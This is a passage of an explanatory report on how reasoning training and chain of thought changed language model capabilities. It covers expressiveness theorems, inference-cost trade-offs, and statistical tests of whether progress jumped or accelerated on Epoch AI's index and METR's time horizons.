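To prove the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the current cell, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there. The right side holds because the computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

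For particular numbers of steps, the results are:

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking five objects |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
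| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, all problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

Li and colleagues explain why a very short chain adds almost nothing. If each step is one of two tokens, a chain of log₂ n steps has only n possible versions. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, with almost no extra depth. This method no longer works for a chain of n steps, which has 2ⁿ possible versions.

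A long chain of thought gives a transformer a growing record that it can search, whereas an LSTM had only a fixed-size summary. This is why the chain can imitate a Turing machine's tape.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any number of steps t that is at least n, increasing t to t^(1+ε) lets a transformer solve new problems, however small ε is. For example, a transformer can solve some problems in n^1.01 steps but not in n. Combining the earlier bounds would have shown this only for an increase from t to t⁹. Unlike the claim about five objects, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about TC⁰.

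### What this means for reasoning training

These theorems are good evidence that written steps change what a transformer can do, but much weaker evidence for the importance of reasoning training, which adjusts the weights and not the number of layers. The theorems apply to any transformer that writes intermediate tokens, including one that a user prompted to think step by step in 2022.

Reasoning training got models to use the extra steps. R1-Zero learned to write chains thousands of tokens long, whereas the worked examples in early prompts were a few sentences long. On problems like repeated squaring, a larger pretraining run would be a poor substitute for those steps unless the developer spent the extra compute on more layers. The compute-equivalent gain on such problems could therefore be very large, but it would have to be attributed to both prompting and reasoning training.

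The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal, who assume a slightly modified transformer design, acknowledge that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. Several later papers examine which weights training can find.

### What training provably learns

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that ordinary gradient-based training can teach a transformer to solve a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰. A one-layer model learned to track states, including rearrangements of five objects, from examples with every step written out. But on rearrangements it could only handle lists up to a constant factor longer than those in its training, because many different rearrangements move a given object to the same place, which draws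 the model's attention to irrelevant parts of the text. Huang and colleagues then trained the model on its own solutions to longer problems, which doubled the length it could handle in each round.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) identifies a more general obstacle. Under its idealised model of learning, a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking a token's position can reliably generalise from short chains to longer ones only on problems in TC⁰. Chain of thought still adds power in principle, but training on short examples can't be relied on to find a solution that also works on longer ones.

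The difficulty is copying long strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues therefore gave each position its own label and had the model record changes by writing the old value beside the new one. With these aids, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine, provided the supply of labels grows with the problem. In 25-million-parameter models trained on problems of length up to 30, the labels alone extended good performance on five-object rearrangements to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. Putting labels in the prompt also helped existing models with up to 70 billion parameters.

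In both studies the models learned from worked steps, whereas reasoning training mainly rewards the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analysed this kind of training. The model is given a starting point and the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always do this in a single pass. A one-layer model rewarded only for the final answer still learned to follow the chain link by link, and could then solve longer problems than it had trained on.

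This worked only if the training included enough easy problems that started near the end of a chain. Because an untrained model wanders, it will almost certainly jump between the chains at some point on a long route. It then finishes at the end of either chain about equally often, so the reward provides almost no information about which steps were good. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that without easy problems, the model stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

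They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of equations. Training only on the hardest level, 15, gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and even a mixture that stopped at level 10 gave 91.6%.

The proof assumes that the starting model already has a slight bias toward stepping forward, which pretraining has to supply. This fits the view that reinforcement learning builds on what the base model already has. But the training turned that slight bias into a method that solves chains of any length, which is much more than making an existing solution more frequent.

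Training can also lead a model to a better method than the one it was first taught. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, first trained a simplified transformer to imitate gradient descent, a standard procedure that approaches the solution of an equation step by step. They then stopped showing it gradient descent's steps and trained it to bring each of its own steps close to the true solution. The model learned the heavy-ball method, a faster procedure that uses the direction of the previous step and had not appeared in its training. Cai and Cao studied only linear regression, and they warn against drawing conclusions from it about training full-scale language models.

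## How much of the gain is paid for with each answer

A developer pays for training once but pays for a chain of thought every time someone asks a question. The transformer added no comparable recurring cost. It reduced the training compute needed for a given result, and it probably made answers cheaper too, because a model that needs less training can usually be smaller.

Early reasoning models could be very expensive to run. According to ARC Prize, the o3 preview cost $27 per puzzle at its cheaper setting, while a person would solve one for about $5. At the end of 2024, a score of 88% on the same benchmark cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. The tenfold estimate for reasoning training leaves out the cost of running the model.

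### Splitting the gain for one Claude model

Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can switch its extended thinking off, which leaves the weights unchanged. At Epoch AI, Ho and Berg used this to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and then to three versions with thinking on. Gains of this kind multiply:

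$$G_{\text{total}}=G_{\text{training}}\times G_{\text{thinking}}$$

Dividing the total gain by the gain with thinking off therefore gives the part due to longer thinking. The two parts were roughly equal. If the total is 10x, each part is about 3.2x, because 3.2 times 3.2 is about 10.

But even with thinking switched off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. The half that Ho and Berg credit to training therefore includes some benefit from longer answers. They mention this as a source of uncertainty but don't correct for it.

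### The same models at equal length

Toby Ord made the correction in October 2025. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, T, on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line:

$$s(T)=a+b\log_{10}T$$

The line gives an estimate of what 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote only as much as 3.5 Sonnet. Ord attributed the difference between that estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

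| Benchmark | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, so the score rose by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, the 6 points from training equal the gain from roughly doubling an answer's length, so training let the model reach the same score with about half the tokens.

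These figures come from a single pair of models, and Ord had to extend the line to shorter answers than 3.7 Sonnet wrote. A straight line also can't be right near 0% or 100%, which matters most for the AIME result. Ord reports that training still accounts for clearly the smaller share of the gain with an S-shaped curve instead. If Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet on a better model than 3.5 Sonnet, the share from reasoning training would be smaller still.

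The main objection is that the longer answers helped only because of the training. A commenter on *How well does RL scale*, a later post by Ord, argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which further thinking stops helping, and asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4 could match the finished model with 100 times as much computation per answer. That seems very unlikely, since majority voting over many attempts helped GPT-4o only slightly on AIME.

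Ord agreed that training had made the longer chains useful, but replied that users still have to pay for them. Both points are right, because reasoning training produced the whole improvement and users pay extra for most of it with every answer.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers another reply, that some of the rise in spending reflects larger tasks. A person charges twice as much for a job that takes twice as long, and a model's costs might grow in the same proportion until it nears the limit of its abilities. This is a good point about models that work on long software projects, but it doesn't affect Ord's table, where both models answered the same questions.

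### How much a right-or-wrong reward can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) presents Ord's second argument, that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess most of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information.

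In reasoning training, the model writes a whole chain of thought before it learns whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result conveys on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. With a chain of 10,000 tokens, the model therefore gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On tasks that take a million tokens, it gets about three million times less. Ord describes the overall reduction as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

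Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold with very little information. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during this training, so the right-or-wrong results conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The base model's pretraining offered about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. If the base model already had most of the necessary skills, it needed only enough information to learn which of them to use.

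Ord anticipates part of this reply, noting that it is nearly always useful to learn whether a method worked, whereas the exact wording of a hasty online comment is hardly worth knowing. Ord also notes that the figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that rewards for partial success could convey more than one bit.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord then looked for the inefficiency in OpenAI's results. On the chart that accompanied o1, 100 times more computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because reinforcement learning produced about half the gain for the same increase, Ord concluded that it would take 10,000 times more of it to match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer.

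In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. But Ord had already reproduced a labelled version of the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, and it confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100. Epoch AI's stronger objections are that the slopes are based on a few data points from early models and that, in smaller experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope would be enough to close the gap Ord found.

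The information argument doesn't fully explain the chart either. A participant in the discussion of Ord's post pointed out that if reinforcement learning needed a constant 10,000 times more compute, its line would shift to the right but be just as steep. Longer chains could explain a shallower line. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

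This inefficiency added little to the cost of training the first reasoning models, because they needed so little reasoning training. Ord estimates that training them cost about 1.01 times as much as training the base model, while getting the best results made each answer about 30 times as expensive. The second argument therefore matters mainly for how much further developers can take reasoning training, and only the first is a reason to count the gain they have already made as smaller.

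### When a larger model would have been cheaper

Whether the extra compute per answer outweighs the compute saved in training depends on how many answers people want. Suppose a reasoning model has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and writes 15 times as many tokens per answer as its base model. A larger non-reasoning model with ten times the base model's pretraining compute would get the same scores.

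Let N be the base model's number of parameters, D the number of tokens in its training text and t the length of an ordinary answer. By the usual approximations, training takes 6ND operations and writing a token takes 2N. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with ten times the compute then has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs 3.2 times as many operations to write each token. The example ignores the compute used to read prompts and the small amount used for reasoning training, and it assumes that an operation costs the same in training and in use.

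For a gain g and a token multiplier m, the larger model costs 6ND(g − 1) more to train, and the reasoning model costs 2Nt(m − √g) more for each answer. The totals are equal after this many answers:

$$n=\frac{3(g-1)}{m-\sqrt{g}}\cdot\frac{D}{t}$$

With g = 10 and m = 15, the first fraction is about 2.28. If D is 10 trillion tokens, roughly Ord's figure for GPT-4, and an ordinary answer has 500 tokens, the larger model becomes cheaper after about 46 billion answers. The next table gives total costs, as multiples of the cost of training the base model, after a year in which every user gets ten answers a day.

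| Users | Answers in a year | Reasoning model | Larger non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.5 million | 1.01 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 3.65 billion | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| 100 million | 365 billion | 92 | 29 |

The reasoning model costs about a tenth as much as the larger model for a specialised service, but more than three times as much for a mass-market product. The two cost the same at about 12.5 million users.

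The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At Ord's figure of 30 times more tokens, the larger model becomes cheaper after 20 billion answers. With a gain of 100 and the original 15 times more tokens, it becomes cheaper after 1.2 trillion. If m is below √g, the larger model never becomes cheaper, because its higher cost per token exceeds the saving from its shorter answers. This can happen when people use the reasoning mode selectively. If only one answer in ten needs long thinking, the average multiplier is 2.4, which is below √10, so the reasoning model costs less however many users it has.

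A multiplier of 15 is roughly right for some tasks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on a test of reasoning over long documents, models needed about ten times as many tokens to match models with roughly ten times their training compute. Extra tokens can substitute for training compute only up to a point, after which they stop helping.

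A larger model is also a riskier investment because the developer has to pay for it before knowing how many people will use it, and in the example it needs about three times as much training text. A reasoning model's costs come as people use it, and those people may be paying. Ord doubts that they will pay enough, though. Many consumers pay about $1 a day, and Ord thinks most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, which leaves room for only a tenfold increase in cost per query. The participant who raised the Grok example expects users to pay much more once models can do longer and more valuable work. That is plausible for programming but less so for everyday questions.

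### How fast the price falls

Token counts and prices, which the example treats as fixed, have both changed quickly. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens that models used on whole benchmarks by their price at the time, so that longer chains of reasoning would raise a model's measured cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better methods accounted for about a factor of 3, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest. On AIME, models that cost $0.10 to test scored about the same as models that cost $1.00 to test three months earlier.

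In its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI also gives a very rough figure of 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

Some of the saving comes from shorter chains. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than 3.7 Sonnet's. On OpenAI's charts, as Ord measured them, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of o3's tokens. Ord attributes this roughly ninefold reduction over two generations to more reinforcement learning, though reasoning training had at first made answers much longer.

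Smaller models cut the cost of each token. Developers can distil a large model's reasoning into a smaller one, but Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The price of equally useful work may therefore be falling more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. Models can also save money by thinking less about easier questions, as R1 does to some extent. In the example, this alone eliminated the larger model's advantage.

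Hardware and the software that runs models are still improving. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

Only shorter chains and selective use reduce the multiplier m, because a larger non-reasoning model would benefit just as much from cheaper chips. If a ninefold reduction applied to the example, the reasoning model would use 1.7 times as many tokens instead of 15 times as many, and it would be cheaper for any number of users. This calculation probably overstates the effect of reasoning training, because the underlying models had improved too. Still, for the scores that o1 reached in 2024, most of the extra cost per answer seems to have been temporary.

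By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. When they held price constant and looked only at models that offered the best score for their price, the yearly improvement on GPQA diamond was about half as large, at 0.68 instead of 1.30 on the logit scale. On AIME it was only slightly smaller, at 2.2 instead of 2.6.

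The AIME result doesn't contradict Ord's 92%, because the two figures measure different things. Ord compared the number of tokens used by two Claude models released four months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked dollar costs across the whole market for 20 months. Over those 20 months, cheaper tokens and better models offset most of the cost of the extra tokens. The GPQA result is less reliable than it looks. When the researchers considered only the seven models that had set new records, holding the price constant made no difference. But with so few models, and with prices and scores rising together, the calculation can hardly separate the two.

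### Which costs belong in an efficiency estimate

Researchers disagree about whether efficiency estimates can fairly compare models that use very different amounts of computation per answer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Their scale includes GPT-4o and o1 at high effort, without adjusting for the computation used per answer. They excluded distilled models because those rely on compute beyond their own final training run. By the same reasoning, one could object to counting the benefit of longer answers without counting the extra computation they require.

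*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small reasoning model that scored higher than the older Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth as much compute to train. Each answer cost more, however, because the model wrote far more tokens at a similar price per token.

The post counts only training compute, mainly because its author is concerned about dangerous uses. In one study, a working cyberattack cost about $24 in model fees, so an attacker would care whether a model can do the job, not what it charges. A critic in the comments replied that training compute was useful in such estimates only because it used to track the total cost, and that it no longer does with reasoning models. The critic also argued that the cost of answers matters for work that people pay for. The critic has the better case in the comparison with the transformer,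 because a claim that two methods saved the same amount should count all their costs.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, sets out two ways of including that cost. One is to compare scores at equal spending, which works well if more spending soon stops helping. The other is to compare the spending needed for an equal score, which works only if both models can reach that score. METR quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models gained mostly by completing more tasks, and completing them more reliably, rather than by doing the same tasks more cheaply. If an older model can't do a task at any price, the cost of the newer model's answer is still worth knowing, but it can't be expressed as a ratio of the two models' costs.

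## Whether it was one jump or a lasting change of pace

Ho and Berg compared models released within about a year of each other, so the tenfold gain they found measures a single step. At the usual growth in training compute, that step is worth about twenty months of progress. If reasoning training also made models improve faster in every later year, its value would keep growing, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A chart of the best available model's ability over time would look different in each case.

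### Telling a jump from a bend

Let y be the best model's ability at time t, and τ the date of a suspected change. One equation covers both possibilities:

$$y=a+bt+d\,J(t)+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

J(t) is 0 before τ and 1 from then on. If there is a jump, d is above zero, and the line moves up by d at τ and keeps its old slope b. If there is a lasting change of pace, c is above zero, and the slope increases to b + c at τ. Both can happen together. Developers might also use up the easy improvements in a year or two and then return to the old pace, which would look like a lasting change of pace at first and a jump later.

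A line with more parameters never fits worse than a simpler one, so a fair test has to penalise the extra parameters. One common measure is the Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC}=n\ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}+2k$$

where n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of the squared errors. Lower is better. A stricter version, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces 2k with k ln n.

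### The break in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method that Ho and colleagues described in their Rosetta Stone paper. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if nobody has given them the same test. The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

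To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the top score on its index when they appeared. It tried 5,000 dates for the change, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterward. A line that bends at that date had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a straight line, which makes it about 13.5 times better supported. On the stricter BIC, the factor was 5.7.

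Epoch AI then repeated the calculation on randomly resampled data to see how much the results varied. The 90% interval is 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 points a year for the later one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3.1x.

A change of some kind is therefore likely, but Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, which rules out a jump by construction. Because it published the scores, one can fit a jump to the same 17 models:

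| Shape | Squared errors left | AIC | Pace afterwards, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 48.8 | 10.9 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 | 15.5 |
| Jump of 7.3 points in December 2024 | 147 | 44.6 | 8.8 |
| Jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 and a steeper slope | 133 | 45.0 | 13.5 |

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December 2024. All three alternatives are better supported than the straight line, but the data hardly distinguish them from one another. The bend is only about 1.7 times better supported than a single jump with no change of pace.

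A single jump of 7.3 points equals ten months of progress at the old pace. A lasting change of pace puts the best models about 12 points ahead of the old trend by the end of 2025 and adds another 7 points to that lead every year.

The early data are also weak. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110, and GPT-3.5 scores 119 only three months later. Epoch AI warns against relying on the values from before 2023, though it says leaving them out doesn't change its conclusions much. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, November 2026) gave the index better-justified uncertainty estimates, but the break analysis used the older method.

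### METR's time horizons

METR measures something easier to picture. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. If a task takes a person m minutes, METR models a system's chance of completing it as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln m)}}$$

The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers describe the pace of growth by its doubling time.

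Epoch AI ran its break test on these data too and found that progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. That would cut a doubling time of seven months to five, for example. The speedup is smaller than the one in the index, and its date fits the arrival of reasoning models much better.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the first version of METR's data gives 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. That raises the rate of doubling by about 22%, which is uncomfortably large compared with a 40% acceleration.

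Errors that affect all tasks alike distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would then understate the difficulty of those tasks, which could change the doubling time.

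*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The faster pace had therefore lasted for two years after the break. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, gives no clear sign that the pace was still increasing, and the changes of task set make small differences in doubling time meaningless.

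The two measures agree better than the 85% and 40% accelerations suggest. Ho and colleagues found that an exponential formula linked their ability scores to METR's horizons fairly well. By that formula, a gain of 8.3 points a year means that horizons double about every 6.4 months. A gain of 15.5 points a year means that they double about every 3.5 months, which is almost exactly the pace METR reported a year later.

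### A test that allowed for both

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) revisited the question with a test that could detect a jump and a steeper slope together. It fitted eight curves to the index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Some were straight or bent lines, others accelerated smoothly, and one consisted of two unconnected lines, the first for models without reasoning training and the second for reasoning models.

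Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data only, checked how well it forecast the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits the past well only because it is flexible. On the first three measures, the two separate lines forecast best overall. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast.

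The best available answer is that it was both a jump and a change of pace, though the size of the change of pace is less certain. Several smooth curves fit each measure nearly as well as two lines did, so the change may have been more gradual. The comparison also favours reasoning models, because once developers had them, they had little reason to put their best work into models without reasoning, and some of the slow progress in those models may reflect neglect.

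WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

### Whether reasoning training was the cause

Reasoning training could have caused the bend in the index even though the estimated date of the bend, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview. Even the 90% interval ends a few weeks before that release. But the fitted line is continuous, so if the scores jumped when o1 arrived, the line would have to start climbing earlier to pass through the middle of the jump. The year before the break was also unusually slow. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was 127.3. A line fitted to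 these points will tend to bend where the flat stretch ends, regardless of what ended it.

Models without a reasoning mode did end it. In May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3, five points above the previous month's best score. METR's horizons show something similar. In the first version of the data, the largest step of 2024 was from 8.6 minutes, for a version of GPT-4 released in late 2023, to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The October update of Sonnet reached 30 minutes, ahead of o1-preview's 22. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to improve Sonnet's programming. If so, reinforcement learning may have contributed to these gains before long chains of thought appeared, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it was used this way.

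Epoch AI can't separate the effect of reasoning itself from the effects of heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, which came at the same time. Better agent tools, the software that lets a model run code or search files, probably raised some scores too. Ho and colleagues took many results from outside sources, which generally did not use the same tools for every model, so the index counts some improvements in tools as improvements in models. Larger training budgets are a weaker explanation because they were already growing in the earlier period, and only faster growth would have made the trend steeper.

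Data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help separate pretraining from what came after it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

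Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss describes the model before reinforcement learning and so can't register any gain from it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, lists some of the losses beside Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
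|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the index rose by 15.5 points while the loss stayed the same. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their index values rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

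This is the strongest evidence that reasoning training caused much of the jump. It also supports Ho and Berg's guesses about which base models OpenAI and Anthropic used. The equal losses don't prove that the base models were identical, and the 15.5-point gain reflects other work after pretraining as well as longer answers. But the equal losses make it hard to argue that better pretraining produced the gain.

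Mowshowitz (2026) draws the same conclusion for a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's loss was not much lower for GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, than for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of the company's progress in between came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. The comparison may be unreliable because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the loss even if the model is no better at prediction.

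### Why 2026 is harder to interpret

OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a bent line to the published losses and found a break in February. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year before the break and fell by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test used only a small sample of text, taken from the company's own code.

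If the acceleration is real, reasoning training can't fully explain the pace of 2026. Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit and describes the other methods as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. The loss data for 2024 and 2025 only partly fit that description. Reasoning training may have drawn on abilities that GPT-4o already had, but loss, the measure Pachocki prefers, hardly improved during those two years of rapid progress.

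AI systems also began to speed up AI research. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3x to 3x plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

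The systems doing this work are both reasoning models and transformers, so one could credit part of the speed-up to reasoning training and, by the same logic, to the transformer. The period from late 2024 to the end of 2025 is more useful for comparing the two advances, because pretraining at OpenAI changed so little during that time.

### Forecasts that the gain would run out

In May 2025 Epoch AI gave a reason to expect growth in reasoning training compute to slow. That compute had grown tenfold in the four months from o1 to o3, but developers could keep up this pace only while reasoning training was a small part of total training compute. R1's reasoning training had taken about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, which is about 170 times as many, or a little over two tenfold increases. At one tenfold increase every three to five months, reasoning training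 would reach the scale of the largest runs in seven to eleven months. After that it could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year.

Reasoning compute that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold a year. Scores seemed to rise with the logarithm of that compute, so if its growth slowed to fourfold a year, they would rise about five times more slowly. Epoch AI also thought that developers might run short of suitable problems, since the training needs large numbers of difficult and varied questions. Ord's argument that reinforcement learning learns little from the compute it uses also suggested a slowdown.

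Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the same opportunity in January 2025, when he wrote that reasoning training was very early on its scaling curve, so that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He called this a "unique 'crossover point'", which implies that the easy gains would not last, and spending can go from $1 million to $1 billion in only three tenfold increases.

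Some forecasters therefore expected METR's trend to return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In that case, the acceleration would have been a one-time gain of less than a year's progress at the old pace.

The forecast about compute seems to have been roughly right. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used between 10% and 100% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, released in July 2025, so the room to increase it cheaply was already shrinking. Progress may have slowed slightly at first. Between o3 in April 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November, the top score on the index rose at about 12 points a year, below the average since the break but well above the earlier pace. But the expected return to the old trend had not happened by November 2026, when METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months.

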